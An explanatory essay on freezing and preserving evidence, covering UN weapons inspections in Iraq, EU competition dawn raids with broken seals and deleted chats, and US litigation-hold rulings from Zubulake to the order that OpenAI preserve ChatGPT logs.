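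Kay demanded entry and insisted that nobody move anything, according to a letter from UNSCOM's chairman, Rolf Ekéus, quoted in the Los Angeles Times article *Iraqis Fire Shots to Bar U.N. Look at Suspect Site* (1991). The base commander refused to let the team search but, apparently not knowing what was on the base, offered it the use of a water tower. About ninety seconds into the inspectors' video, clouds of dust rise behind the base. A convoy of more than 85 vehicles was leaving through a small emergency exit that nobody had spotted in the photographs, although American analysts had assured Kay that the base had no back exit. Kay sent three people to the back. Iraqi soldiers fired over their heads and tried to take their cameras, but the three got their pictures.

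The freeze order held for only a few minutes, even though inspectors were at the front gate and had given almost no notice before arriving. The IAEA's *Iraq's Non-Compliance with Its Safeguards Obligations* (1991) records that Iraq had ignored the same order at Abu Ghraib. Iraq still drove the calutrons away, but the surprise arrival allowed inspectors to photograph them close up. Until then the best evidence had been satellite images, which Washington would not allow the team to show the Iraqis. On July 7 Iraq admitted to a large secret program for enriching uranium.

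### Destroying the weapons, and the proof

The photographs also prompted Iraq to decide what to do about everything else it was hiding. Iraq later said it set up a committee to do this on June 30, chaired by the senior minister Tariq Aziz. According to an UNSCOM briefing published in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Iraq Concealment* (2008), the committee chose to declare the nuclear program and, as UNSCOM understood it, to destroy much of the rest in secret.

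Iraq did not disclose until March 1992 that it had hidden 85 missiles and more than 130 warheads from UNSCOM and had destroyed them in July 1991, with no inspector present and no full record, according to the United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1996). Tucker writes that the Iraqis also cleared Salman Pak, a biological research site, two weeks before the first biological inspectors arrived there in August 1991. They tore down several buildings, crushed a steel test chamber, bulldozed the ground and burned so many papers that melted binders lay around the site.

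Some of what Iraq had marked for destruction survived. A major in the Special Republican Guard, the force that protected Saddam Hussein, hid missile-making equipment at a private villa until March 1992, when the Guard took it back. Iraq never declared this, and UNSCOM learned of it from the major and others who took part.

UNSCOM was therefore trying to count weapons that were mostly fragments in the ground, with help from people who had already lied about them, but it could check their stories against old aerial photographs. Iraq said that in July 1991 it had sent ten vehicles carrying missile parts to a dry riverbed called Al Alam for destruction. The photographs showed more than 100 vehicles there, and Iraq never explained the others. The United Nations' *Letter dated 27 January 1999 from the Permanent Representatives of the Netherlands* (1999) recounts that UNSCOM asked for vehicle logs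 and checkpoint records, and Iraq said it had none. Iraq also maintained for six years that it had destroyed its launchers in July, then changed the date to October after photographs disproved the first story. The photographs gave UNSCOM a record of vehicle movements that Iraq could not destroy, but they did not show what was inside the vehicles.

### A freeze on the whole country

On August 15, 1991, the UN Security Council unanimously adopted *Resolution 707 (1991)*, which ordered Iraq to stop trying to conceal its banned weapons programs and to stop "any movement or destruction of any material or equipment" connected with them. According to the Iraq Inquiry's *UK Iraq strategy 1990 to 2000*, part of the official British investigation into the 2003 war, Iraq could still move or destroy such things if it first notified the inspectors and got their consent.

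This freeze was much broader than any in an arms-control treaty. It covered the whole country, had no end date, and applied without anyone having to name a site.

To use the exception and ask permission to move a calutron, Iraq would have had to admit that it owned one. The rule was easy to follow only for a government that had already declared everything. The clause also did not make clear whether it covered records. The Council listed records among the things that inspectors could see, but it banned moving or destroying only "material or equipment", and a lawyer could argue over whether a file counts as material.

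The order in Resolution 707 came weeks too late to preserve the weapons that Iraq blew up in July, and it did not keep the remaining equipment in place. Before UNSCOM first arrived in 1991, Iraq had removed 197 pieces of glass production equipment from its main chemical weapons plant. It kept moving them between sites in Baghdad in shipping containers until 1996, breaching the resolution for nearly five years while UNSCOM was in the country.

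### Four days in a parking lot

In September 1991 the inspectors did save some records. Acting on an American tip, another team led by Kay entered a building in Baghdad and found documents and microfilm about nuclear weapon design. On September 24 Iraqi soldiers held the inspectors in the parking lot and told them they could go if they left the papers behind. Kay gave live interviews to CNN over a satellite telephone, the Los Angeles Times (1991) reported. After four days, Iraq let the team leave with the documents. The Los Angeles Times' *U.N. Sleuth Credits Allied Data on Iraq* reports that inspectors seized 45,000 pages late that month.

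These papers survived because the inspectors were already holding them when the argument started. Nobody knows what Iraq had taken out of the building before then.

Inspectors found it harder to surprise Iraq. Tucker describes Iraqi agents bugging the inspectors' hotel rooms and offices and placing spies in UNSCOM's Baghdad operation. Inspectors needed helicopters to reach sites far from Baghdad, and Iraq insisted on 15 hours' notice of flights so that its air defenses would not shoot at the helicopters. Teams responded by naming a large block of airspace instead of a destination, but an official with something hidden inside that block would still have had most of a day to move it. After 1992, inspectors repeatedly raided suspected sites and found nothing.

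Ekéus told reporters, in the United Nations' *Press Briefing* (1996), that Iraq had admitted to storing material on trucks in the years before August 1995. The trucks drove around the country when inspectors came near and returned after the inspectors left. A freeze that begins when a team names a site would be of little use against this, since the trucks could already be gone.

In August 1995, Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of Iraq's weapons industry, fled to Jordan. On August 20 the government led UNSCOM to a chicken farm at Haidar and handed over 150 crates of documents, which it blamed Kamel for hiding. The documents showed how badly Iraq had misled the inspectors for four years. They included instructions from 1991 for the al-Atheer nuclear weapons plant to send its documents to hiding places, alter the buildings and hold practice inspections.

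Even this handover was incomplete. Aerial pictures showed that someone had removed several shipping containers from the farm shortly before UNSCOM arrived. The crates Iraq handed over held nothing from the Ministry of Defense or about the production techniques Iraq had mastered. Iraq said the rest had burned a few days earlier at a different farm.

### Can inspectors freeze a building by surrounding it?

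UNSCOM then began looking for the people and units that had hidden the evidence, which took inspectors to ministries and to the bases of Saddam Hussein's guards. Iraq often kept the inspectors out, so they tried to secure the sites from the perimeter.

On March 8, 1996, Iraq stopped a team of 43 UN inspectors from entering an Irrigation Ministry building in Baghdad. The inspectors camped outside and photographed everyone who went in or out. After 18 hours, Iraq's deputy prime minister, Tariq Aziz, and UNSCOM's chairman, Rolf Ekéus, agreed that some of them could search the building, and they found an incinerator burning. Asked about it, Iraq's ambassador to the UN replied, "Every building has some kind of smoke coming out." UNSCOM's deputy chairman, Charles Duelfer, conceded that any incriminating documents had probably been destroyed by the time the inspectors got in.

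Aziz, by then deputy prime minister, defended the delays at the ministry and other sites that month in a letter to the Security Council quoted by the Iraq Inquiry. He wrote that it was "not realistic" to allege that Iraq had removed equipment or burned documents, because more than 50 inspectors with 16 vehicles had surrounded the sites and helicopters had watched from above before the inspectors went in and searched.

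This argument is reasonable for equipment. Fifty people with a helicopter would probably notice a missile launcher leaving a ministry in central Baghdad, but they could not see an official carrying a file down to the basement. For documents, Aziz's argument depends entirely on the later search, and a search cannot find documents that have already been burned.

In June, Iraq refused inspectors access to four of the six sites they wanted to inspect, citing national security. On June 12, the Security Council adopted Resolution 1060, which deplored the refusals and demanded immediate and unrestricted access. Iraq refused access again the next day.

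### The deal on sensitive sites

Ekéus flew to Baghdad and came back on June 22, 1996, with an agreement. Iraq promised immediate, unconditional access to every site. In return, UNSCOM would use special procedures, or "modalities", at a small number of sensitive sites. Iraq identified these as belonging to its intelligence and security services, the Republican Guard and the Special Republican Guard.

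Ekéus described the trade to the Iraq Inquiry in 2011. Inspectors would accept some delay before entering a site, but while they waited they would control its entrances and exits and watch it from their helicopters. In his view, this guaranteed inspections of even the most sensitive places. Every member of the Security Council except the United States and Britain welcomed the arrangement.

The objection, as Blix later put it, was that the deal limited rights the Council had granted without limits. He added that the Iraqis certainly saw it that way too. A declassified US Department of Defense note, *Why did UNSCOM Executive Director Ekeus agree to the sensitive site modalities*, says that Ekéus believed there was no other way to make Iraq comply, but that Baghdad went on to use the modalities to delay and limit access.

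I find it hard to blame Ekéus much for this. The right to immediate access existed on paper, but Iraq had just refused it twice in a week while the Security Council watched. A delay with the exits guarded was better than leaving inspectors stuck in a parking lot. The deal assumed, however, that the inspectors would at least reach the site, and within a month they could not. On July 16 and again on July 18, Iraqi officials blocked a team on the road, saying that the road ran through "presidential areas", so the team never reached the exits it was supposed to control.

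After Ekéus called off the mission, Aziz offered a visit, which took place on July 21. The place turned out to be a transport and communications site of the Special Republican Guard. The Iraqis acknowledged that some vehicle movements nearby might have looked suspicious. They said the vehicles had been carrying concrete pillars about the size and shape of a Scud missile, and UNSCOM asked where the pillars were now.

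In June 1997 Iraq also interfered with UNSCOM's helicopter flights and endangered the crews, according to UNSCOM's *Chronology of Main Events*. That same month it blocked teams from several more sites. UNSCOM complained that Iraq was trying to exclude some places from the modalities and to invent new categories of large sites that would be closed to inspectors, the Iraq Inquiry reports.

### Missing files, 1997 and 1998

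According to UNSCOM's 1999 report, as summarized by the Iraq Inquiry, when inspectors did get inside during these years, they regularly found missing files, emptied rooms and wiped computers, and they saw convoys moving in response to inspections. Aerial pictures taken during the 1996 and 1997 inspections also showed many vehicles moving at Special Republican Guard sites.

In the clearest loss of a record, Iraqi officials took a document out of a chief inspector's hands in July 1998. The inspection team had found the document, which listed the chemical munitions Iraq had used in the 1980s. According to its figures, Iraq had dropped about 6,000 fewer chemical bombs than it had declared, so 6,000 more might have been left over. Iraq kept the document even after the Security Council demanded it back. UNSCOM knew the document's contents but could not examine it.

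In December 1998 UNSCOM told the Council that it could not do its disarmament work without full cooperation. According to the Iraq Inquiry, Aziz replied that Iraq had cooperated fully and complained, among other things, that a large team looking for concealed material had arrived without the agreed notice. The inspectors left, the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for four days, and inspections stopped for almost four years.

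In its last major report, included in a 1999 letter from the United Nations, UNSCOM suggested regional bases in Mosul and Basra as well as Baghdad. It estimated that inspectors could then reach practically every listed site in Iraq within two hours. The report also warned against agreeing to "sanctuaries in time", periods when Iraq could predict that no inspectors would arrive. Inspectors were still seeking faster access and greater secrecy more than seven years after Resolution 707 had ordered Iraq not to move evidence.

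### A legal power to close the roads

Resolution 1441, which the Security Council adopted in November 2002, gave inspectors the power to freeze a site, which Kay had lacked at Falluja. They could declare an exclusion zone that included the surrounding area and the roads leading to the site. Iraq had to suspend all ground and air movement inside the zone so that nothing in the site was changed or removed. This was stricter than the Chemical Weapons Convention, which would let a truck leave. On a natural reading, the wording also covered shredding and deleting, although only somebody inside the building could have checked.

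The inspectors now came from the IAEA and from UNMOVIC, which had replaced UNSCOM and was led by Blix. They returned on November 27, 2002, and left in March 2003, just before the invasion. It is unclear how often, if ever, they formally invoked the zones. They may have had little need to. Blix told the Security Council in January 2003 that Iraq had let inspectors into every site they had asked for, promptly in all cases but one. A freeze matters little when inspectors enter within minutes, so these four months provide almost no evidence of whether an exclusion zone would have kept a site unchanged for a day.

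UNMOVIC later wrote that its power to go anywhere in Iraq at any time was unlikely to be a model for other inspections. Iraq had lost a war and was under an oil embargo, and few governments will voluntarily let foreign inspectors close their roads.

### What was there to find?

In early 2003 people outside Iraq were confident that it was still hiding weapons. The Iraq Inquiry records claims that missiles were on trucks that were "continually on the move" and that banned materials were concealed in hospitals. UNMOVIC was more careful, listing about 100 of what it called unresolved disarmament issues, meaning things it could not account for, without saying that they existed.

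After the invasion, the American-led Iraq Survey Group searched the country with no Iraqi government to obstruct it. Kay, its first leader, still described Iraq's weapons programs as "elaborately shielded by security and deception operations" in 2003 testimony reproduced by American Rhetoric. Duelfer succeeded him and delivered the final report in 2004. The group judged that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons and ended its nuclear program in 1991, and that it appeared to have destroyed its undeclared biological weapons in 1991 and 1992. The group found some old chemical munitions but no stockpile, and no sign that Iraq had kept Scud-type missiles after 1991.

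Iraq's earlier concealment was real. It hid the calutrons in 1991, its biological weapons program until 1995, the chicken-farm documents for about four years and the glass equipment for longer. In 1995 it was also secretly importing guidance parts for long-range missiles. The document that officials took back in July 1998 was real too. But Iraq had probably had no large stockpile of usable weapons since the summer after the war, although many people thought its behavior was protecting one. UNSCOM was badly wrong about this. In the late 1990s it thought it "highly likely" that full access would uncover banned items.

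That changes how some of the episodes look. Tucker attributed the failed raids after 1992 mainly to leaks. There were leaks, but some of those sites may have had nothing to remove. The convoys of 1996 and 1997 are also ambiguous. Ekéus had pointed out at the 1996 press briefing that the organizations hiding weapons also guarded Saddam Hussein and his family. A guard unit that rushed its vehicles out when foreigners approached might have been moving missile parts, files, the president's communications equipment, or possibly even concrete pillars. Helicopters and aerial photographs could show that something had left, which was enough to establish a breach, but inspectors had to search the whole country to establish what the trucks had not been carrying.

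The missing records hurt Iraq as well. If Iraq had destroyed its weapons in front of UNSCOM in July 1991, or had at least filmed the destruction and kept lists, it would have had evidence to show in 1998 and again in 2003. Its explanation for having none was that "it was not foreseen that Iraq needed to prove the destruction to anybody."

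## How do competition inspectors protect evidence during an unannounced visit?

UN inspectors in Iraq often lost evidence while they were travelling to a site or waiting at its gate. Competition inspectors in the European Union try to prevent both kinds of loss by arriving unannounced and giving notice in person, so the officials who enforce the freeze are already in the building when it begins. Employees have still tampered with evidence during these visits, because inspectors need hours or days to reach every mailbox and phone.

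The inspectors work for the European Commission, the EU's executive, which enforces the rules against cartels and abuse of market power. In a cartel, competitors secretly agree on prices or divide up customers, and the proof may be a few messages between sales managers. The Commission's powers come from Regulation 1/2003, an EU law in force since May 2004. Lawyers call the visits dawn raids, although they usually start during office hours.

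### From the reception desk to the last phone

Inspectors begin by handing over a certified copy of the decision that orders the inspection, according to the European Commission's *Explanatory note on Commission inspections* (2024). Someone at the company signs for it, and the inspectors record the time of delivery to the minute. The company must preserve evidence from that moment. The inspectors don't have to justify the decision. They can occupy the offices of their choice before the company's lawyers arrive, and will wait only briefly for them before opening files.

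The inspectors can then stop data from changing. They can require the company's IT staff to block individual accounts, disconnect running computers from the network, turn on the litigation-hold settings in its software and provide administrator access. If asked, the company must also supply log files showing how its staff carried out these requests. The company still does much of the freezing itself, as a missile base did, but here an inspector can watch the technician do it.

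The search covers servers, cloud storage, laptops, phones and backup tapes. It also covers private phones that employees use for work and have on the premises. Inspectors can make an exact duplicate of a disk, including any deleted files they recover, and search that instead of the original. Once they have a good copy, deleting the original achieves very little, so freezing a device matters mainly until they have copied it.

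Inspectors can seal a room, a cabinet or a set of records to protect paper and unfinished work overnight. They write one record when they attach the seal and another, describing its condition, when they remove it. If they run out of time, they may take a copy of the remaining data to Brussels in a sealed envelope and invite the company to watch them open it.

During the inspection and after the inspectors leave, the company must take "all appropriate measures" to preserve evidence and must tell its staff to do the same. Deleting business records, even negligently, can count as obstruction, and the Commission can fine the company up to 1 percent of its total turnover in the previous year. But the company can keep trading, so this freeze is much cheaper than one that stops trucks or production.

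### The word VOID on a door in Munich

On the evening of May 29, 2006, inspectors at the Munich offices of E.ON Energie, part of the German energy group E.ON, locked the collected documents in a room and put a seal across the door and its frame. The seal was a plastic film sticker. If someone peels it off, some of the adhesive stays on the surface and the word VOID appears on the film. Pressing the sticker back down does not make the word disappear.

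The next morning the inspectors found VOID showing on the seal, which had also shifted by about two millimeters.

A seal like this doesn't stop someone with a key from opening the door, but it makes the entry hard to hide. E.ON denied that anyone had opened the door and argued that the seal had given a false positive. It pointed out that the sticker was past its recommended shelf life, and suggested that a cleaner might have wiped it with a strong cleaning product or that vibration or humidity could have loosened it. The Commission had an expert examine these explanations and concluded that none of them accounted for what the inspectors saw.

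The European Commission fined E.ON €38 million in January 2008 over a broken seal. The EU's General Court upheld the fine in December 2010, and the Court of Justice rejected E.ON's appeal in November 2012. The General Court held that the Commission had to prove that someone had broken the seal, but not that anyone had entered the room or touched the documents. This mattered because the inspectors had not yet copied or listed the documents, so they could not have told whether any were missing.

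E.ON lost, but false positives are a reasonable concern. Suppose that one seal in 500 shows VOID without any interference and that companies break one in 1,000. Two out of three alarms would then be false. These numbers are invented, but they show why a seal needs a very low rate of false alarms if the penalty is automatic. A second sign of tampering also helps. Old adhesive or cleaning fluid might explain the lettering in Munich, but would less easily explain why the sticker had moved.

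Inspectors found the next broken seal in April 2010, on an office door at Lyonnaise des Eaux, a French water company owned by Suez Environnement. The company accepted the facts and said an employee had broken the seal by accident. The Commission fined the two companies €8 million in 2011. The accident was not a complete defence because the rule also covers negligence, but the fine was much smaller than E.ON's.

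### Blocked mailboxes and a deleted chat

Inspectors can ask a company to block email accounts, since sealing an office does not stop employees from opening their mailboxes from home. In November 2009 the Commission raided two Czech energy companies in Prague, Energetický a průmyslový holding (EPH) and EP Investment Advisors. The General Court recounts that the team had seven people from the Commission and four from the Czech competition office. The team asked the companies to block the email accounts of four people in key positions. Citron (2012), in *Crackdown on IT Obstruction of Dawn Raids*, explains that the accounts were to stay blocked until further notice, so that nobody could modify them.

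On the second day, the inspectors found that someone had changed the password of one account so its owner could get back in. On the third day, they learned that an employee had asked the IT department to divert incoming messages from some of the blocked accounts. The diversion mattered because inspectors also want to read messages employees exchange during the raid, according to the European Commission's *EC welcomes General Court judgment confirming its inspection powers*. People who have just learned they are under investigation may well write to each other about it.

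The Commission fined the companies €2.5 million in March 2012, its first fine specifically for obstructing an IT search. They challenged the decision, arguing in part that nobody had shown any loss of data. The General Court rejected the challenge in November 2014 because the inspectors had lost exclusive control of the account, and the Commission did not have to prove that anyone had altered or deleted a message. The Commission had rewritten its explanatory note in March 2013. According to the National Law Review, the new version stated explicitly, for the first time, that companies must provide IT staff to help block accounts.

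In the most recent of these four cases, the Commission raided several companies in the consumer fragrance industry in March 2023, including International Flavors & Fragrances (IFF). After hearing about the inspection, a senior IFF employee deleted WhatsApp messages exchanged with a competitor. The inspectors later asked to see the employee's phone, found signs of the deletion and recovered the messages, according to the European Commission's *Questions and answers on the Commission's decision to fine IFF* (2024).

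IFF did not contest any of this, admitted the deletion on the spot, and helped restore the data the same day. The Commission set the fine at 0.3 percent of turnover and then halved it for cooperation, to €15.9 million. The deletion was still a breach even though the messages were recovered, because the company had handed over an incomplete record.

Even with inspectors in the building, the employee had time to delete a chat after hearing the news and before the inspectors took the phone. But their presence made the tampering much easier to catch. In all four cases the inspectors noticed it during the visit, because they came back to the door, the mailbox or the phone while the traces were still fresh. The cases do not show how often companies tamper successfully, since companies are fined only for tampering that is detected.

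The Commission also punishes companies for withholding information outside raids. In September 2025 it fined the French artificial-turf company Eurofield and Unanime Sport €172,000 for an incomplete answer to a written request for information. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb describes the Commission as "less ready to overlook procedural missteps" in *EC Publishes 2025 Competition Policy Report*.

### Would destroying the evidence have paid?

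The European Commission wants fines for tampering to be high enough that companies don't accept one to avoid a larger fine for the cartel. The fines and percentages in this table come from the Commission, and the last column shows 1 percent of the same turnover.

| Case | Fine | Share of turnover | Approximate maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| E.ON, 2008 | €38 million | 0.14% | €270 million |
| Suez, 2011 | €8 million | 0.065% | €123 million |
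| EPH, 2012 | €2.5 million | 0.25% | €10 million |
| IFF, 2024 | €15.9 million | 0.15% | €106 million |

The Commission's fines have therefore reached at most a quarter of the maximum allowed. Fines for cartels can reach 10 percent of turnover. In a separate case in 2009, the Commission fined E.ON €553 million for agreeing with the French company GDF Suez not to compete in each other's gas markets, more than fourteen times the fine for the seal.

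Suppose a company facing a €553 million fine is certain that inspectors will catch it tampering and that this will cost it €38 million. On those figures alone, it still gains if destroying documents lowers its chance of the larger fine by more than about seven percentage points. The General Court later cut E.ON's gas fine to €320 million, which would raise the threshold to about twelve points. If the company has only an even chance of being caught, both thresholds fall by half. Destroying one damaging file could easily lower the chance of the larger fine by that much.

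The Commission can also treat obstruction as a reason to increase the cartel fine instead of punishing it separately. In a 2007 case about price-fixing for professional videotape, it raised Sony's fine by 30 percent, or about €11 million, to €47.2 million because one employee had refused to answer questions and another had shredded documents during the inspection. A company that destroys evidence can also lose its chance of leniency, the program under which the Commission waives or reduces fines for cartel members that confess.

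A cartel's records are also unusually hard to destroy completely, because a message to a competitor leaves a copy on the competitor's phone and the Commission often raids several companies at once. The IFF employee could delete only the copy on their own phone.

Still, these fines look too small to deter a company that has a very incriminating file and a good chance of destroying it unnoticed. Detecting the deletion and recovering the data probably protects evidence better than the fine, since the company gains nothing if the deletion fails. The company also pays the fine, even though the person holding the phone decides whether to delete. The senior employee at IFF was one of the people the Commission was investigating, and such a person might worry more about their own job than about 0.15 percent of the company's turnover.

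### Can the duty begin before the raid?

Under EU rules, a company's duty to preserve evidence during an inspection starts when officials deliver their decision to it. A company that hears that inspectors are at a competitor's office, or suspects that another member of the cartel has confessed, may have days to clear out its files before that duty applies.

The United Kingdom tried to close this gap with the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, which added a duty to the country's main competition law from January 1, 2025. Anyone who knows or suspects that the Competition and Markets Authority is investigating, or is likely to investigate, a suspected breach of competition law must not falsify, conceal or destroy documents they know or suspect would be relevant. The authority can fine a business up to 1 percent of its worldwide turnover for breaching this duty. Courts impose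 a similar duty on companies once they expect a lawsuit.

The British rule depends on what a person suspected, so it covers an executive who starts shredding documents after reading about a raid on a rival. Breaches can be difficult to prove, because the authority may have to show what the executive suspected at the time and what the destroyed file contained. In an EU inspection, the duty begins when the inspector hands over the decision, so both sides know exactly when it started.

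The EU is considering a different remedy, which would let the European Commission impose a freeze without carrying out an inspection. In July 2025 the Commission's *Call for Evidence for an Impact Assessment* (2025) included an option for a "self-standing power" to order companies to preserve digital and physical information. Another option would separate the Commission's inspection power from its power to enter buildings and extend the inspection power to all business records, wherever the company stores them. This would matter for a company whose Brussels office contains little except laptops connected to servers elsewhere.

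Competition authorities in EU countries generally supported preservation orders, according to the European Commission's *Revision of Regulation 1/2003* (2025). Companies, lawyers and other respondents had mixed views on most of the proposed changes and wanted any new investigative powers to come with safeguards. The Commission planned to propose a law in the third quarter of 2026, consult the European Parliament until mid-2027 and have EU governments adopt it in 2027 or 2028, so the new power would not exist before 2027. In April 2026, the Commission's *Revision of Regulation 1/2003* web page listed the completed consultation and a workshop but no proposal.

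A preservation order would be quicker and cheaper than sending a team, and could reach many companies on the same morning. It could also protect records while the Commission was still deciding whether to inspect. But no officials would be in the building when the duty began. At EPH, inspectors found the changed password within a day because they were using the account. If a company received only a letter, the Commission might not discover a changed password until it sent inspectors, and by then the company could have had weeks to read and delete emails.

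## When must a company stop deleting evidence?

In the United States, a company must stop deleting relevant records once it reasonably expects a lawsuit, even if nobody has asked it to keep them. The company has to work out that date itself, and a judge may choose a different one two years later, usually after somebody has asked for a file that no longer exists. In an EU raid, by contrast, the duty begins when inspectors are in the building, and the time is recorded.

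### Backup tapes at UBS

The best-known guide to the duty to preserve evidence is a discrimination case. Laura Zubulake, who sold Asian shares for the bank UBS, complained to the federal agency that handles workplace discrimination on August 16, 2001. UBS fired her in October, and she sued in February 2002. She wanted her managers' e-mails, but UBS had lost several months of backup tapes.

In *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg LLC*, the federal judge Shira Scheindlin (2003) had to decide when UBS should have started preserving evidence. The latest possible date was August 16, but she chose April, four months earlier, because by then nearly everyone who worked with Zubulake thought she might sue. Staff had been marking e-mails about her as privileged legal communications, though no lawyer had sent or received them. If only one or two colleagues had worried about a lawsuit, the whole firm would not normally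 have had to preserve evidence.

Once the duty begins, the company has to start a litigation hold. Its lawyers first work out who is likely to have relevant records, since a large company does not have to keep every e-mail. The IT department switches off automatic deletion for those people and sets aside their backup tapes, which new backups would otherwise overwrite. The lawyers then tell the staff concerned what to keep, speak directly to the most important ones, and repeat the instruction from time to time, because a case can last for years. The case note *Zubulake IV* describes another option, copying the whole computer system on the day the duty begins and filing later documents separately.

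UBS's lawyers did tell staff to keep documents, but some staff deleted relevant e-mails anyway. New York Legal Ethics' *Duty to Preserve E-Data When Litigation Threatens* lists the lawyers' own mistakes. They never told one key employee about the hold, never asked another for her files and failed to protect relevant tapes. They also misunderstood where one woman kept her data, which a few simple questions would have cleared up. Scheindlin blamed both the bank and its lawyers but held that the duty ultimately rests on the company, according to Mondaq's *What we have here is a failure to communicate…*

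In 2003 Scheindlin refused to tell the jury that it could hold the missing tapes against UBS (an adverse inference instruction), because Zubulake had not shown that the tapes would have helped her. UBS only had to pay for questioning some witnesses again. By July 2004 more deletions had come to light, and Scheindlin found that UBS had acted willfully and approved the instruction for the deleted e-mails. In April 2005 the jury awarded Zubulake about $29 million, though nobody can say how much of that was due to the instruction.

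### Rule 37(e), step by step

American courts did not agree on how badly a company had to behave before a judge could give such an instruction. In several regions, including New York, carelessness could be enough, as *Rule 37(e)* (2015) recounts. Companies complained that this pushed them to keep almost everything. Since December 2015, a revised Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 37(e) has governed lost electronic data in federal lawsuits. A judge works through it roughly like this:

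1. Should the party have kept the data? The rule creates no duty of its own. It relies on the older test of whether the party was already in a lawsuit or should have expected one, according to the Federal Judicial Center's *Amendments to the Federal Rules of Practice and Procedure* (2015). A paper published by the U.S. Courts had considered listing specific events that would start the duty, which would have made the date easier to identify.
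2. Did the party lose the data because it failed to take reasonable steps? If it took reasonable steps and lost the data anyway, the judge cannot punish it under this rule. The drafters did not expect perfection, as JD Supra's *The Rules of Preservation* points out.
3. Is the data really gone? If the other side can get the same messages from a backup or from the person who received them, the judge goes no further.
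4. Did the loss hurt the other side? If so, the judge may order measures "no greater than necessary" to repair the harm. The judge might make the party pay costs, for example, or bar it from using related evidence.
5. Did the party intend to deprive the other side of the data? Only then may the judge presume that the data was unfavorable, tell the jury that it may or must presume so, or decide the whole case against the party. The judge does not need a separate finding of harm for this.

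The third question makes the American rule much more lenient than the EU's when deleted evidence is recovered. The European Commission fined IFF even though its inspectors had recovered the deleted messages, whereas an American judge applying Rule 37(e) would probably not have imposed sanctions.

The fifth question protects careless companies from the worst sanctions, but it also gives dishonest companies a reason to look careless. A manager who deliberately leaves automatic deletion running and calls it a mistake loses the same messages as one who deletes them by hand, but the intent is harder to prove. The 2006 version of the rule protected companies even more. It generally barred sanctions for data lost through the "routine, good-faith operation" of a computer system, as the text reproduced by e-Discovery Team shows.

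The new rule does not apply to paper. In a court that accepts carelessness as enough, a company could therefore face a harsher sanction for carelessly shredding the only copy of a paper memo than for carelessly deleting the only copy of an electronic one.

### "No more shredding"

Rule 37(e) applies to parties in lawsuits. Prosecutors need a criminal law to punish someone who destroys evidence, and in 2001 the US law had a gap.

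The accounting firm Arthur Andersen audited Enron, an energy company that was hiding large losses. On October 19, 2001, Andersen received a copy of a letter showing that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices the stock market, was investigating Enron. Andersen's written policy required staff to discard unneeded papers but barred them from destroying anything related to threatened litigation. Over the next few days, managers repeatedly reminded the Enron team to follow the policy, and the team began shredding paper and deleting files on a large scale. It stopped only after the SEC served Andersen with a formal demand for documents on November 8. The next day, a secretary passed on the lead auditor's instruction to stop shredding.

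The team acted as if the duty to preserve began when the demand arrived. Under the test that Scheindlin later applied in the UBS case, the duty would have begun by October 19, so the team spent most of three weeks destroying records it should have kept.

Prosecutors had to charge Andersen with corruptly persuading its employees to destroy documents, because the law they used did not clearly cover a person who shredded documents alone. A jury convicted the firm in June 2002, and it gave up auditing public companies that summer. In 2005 the Supreme Court unanimously threw out the conviction because the trial judge's instructions had allowed the jury to convict without finding that Andersen knew it was doing wrong or had any particular proceeding in mind.

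In July 2002, Congress enacted section 1519 of Title 18 of the US Code, under which anyone who knowingly destroys, alters or falsifies a record to obstruct a federal investigation can go to prison for up to 20 years. The law also covers acts "in contemplation" of an investigation, so the investigation does not need to have started. A companion provision, section 1512(c), punishes people who destroy a record to keep it out of an official proceeding.

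These laws can punish the employee who deletes a file, not only the company. They apply more narrowly to physical evidence. In 2015 the Supreme Court overturned the section 1519 conviction of a fisherman accused of having undersized grouper thrown overboard. It held that a "tangible object" under the law must be something that records or preserves information, which would include a hard disk but probably not a missile canister.

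### Google's 24-hour chats

Google's internal messaging system let employees choose whether to keep a conversation. If "history" was off, which was the default for one-on-one chats, the system deleted messages after 24 hours. Google placed employees under litigation holds for its antitrust cases and automatically preserved their e-mail. It left their chat settings unchanged and told them to switch history on if they were discussing something relevant. Google did not switch history on for them centrally until February 2023, well over two years after the first of these lawsuits.

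This hold depended on hundreds of individual decisions, many of them by people whose own conduct was under investigation. An empty chat window didn't show whether an employee had forgotten to press the switch or deliberately avoided it.

Epic Games, the maker of *Fortnite*, had sued Google in August 2020 over its app store. In March 2023 Judge James Donato in San Francisco found that Google had failed to take reasonable steps to preserve the chats and had intended to keep them out of the case. He noted that Google could easily have switched history on for everybody under the hold. Donato made Google pay legal costs and later told the jury that it could infer, but did not have to, that the deleted chats would have hurt Google. In December 2023 the jury found for Epic on every count.

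Judges sitting without juries in two government cases imposed no sanction for the chats. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally kept a monopoly in internet search. He declined to punish Google over the chats because a sanction would not have changed his conclusion. But he said he was not condoning what Google had done, and warned that it might "not be so lucky in the next one".

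The next ruling, in April 2025, concerned Google's advertising technology. Judge Leonie Brinkema wrote that Google's "systemic disregard" of the rules on preserving evidence might well deserve sanctions. But the surviving evidence was enough for her to find Google liable for illegal monopolies, and she saw no need to impose sanctions at that time.

Google lost all three cases, so deleting the chats does not appear to have helped it. But the two government rulings show a weakness in sanctions as a deterrent. A judge may see no point in imposing them when there is enough other evidence, but when there is too little, it is harder to know what the missing chats contained. Intent was relatively easy to establish here because Google had a written policy, a visible switch and years of surviving e-mail about both.

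### The order to keep deleted ChatGPT conversations

The largest known dispute over a preservation order concerns ChatGPT's output logs, the records of what users asked and what it replied. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft on December 27, 2023, for using its articles to train AI models, and other news organizations later joined. They wanted the logs to find out how often ChatGPT had reproduced their articles.

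OpenAI was keeping tens of billions of these conversations, but when a user deleted a chat, it normally erased the chat from its systems within 30 days. In January 2025 the news organizations asked for an order to preserve the logs. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused to order "wholesale preservation" but asked whether OpenAI could separate or anonymize the deleted chats. By May, OpenAI still had not said whether it would do so without an order.

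In *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, Wang (2025) ordered OpenAI on May 13 to "preserve and segregate" all output logs that it would otherwise delete from then on, even if a user had asked for the deletion or a privacy law might require it. The lawsuit was by then more than 16 months old, and the order could not bring back anything OpenAI had already erased.

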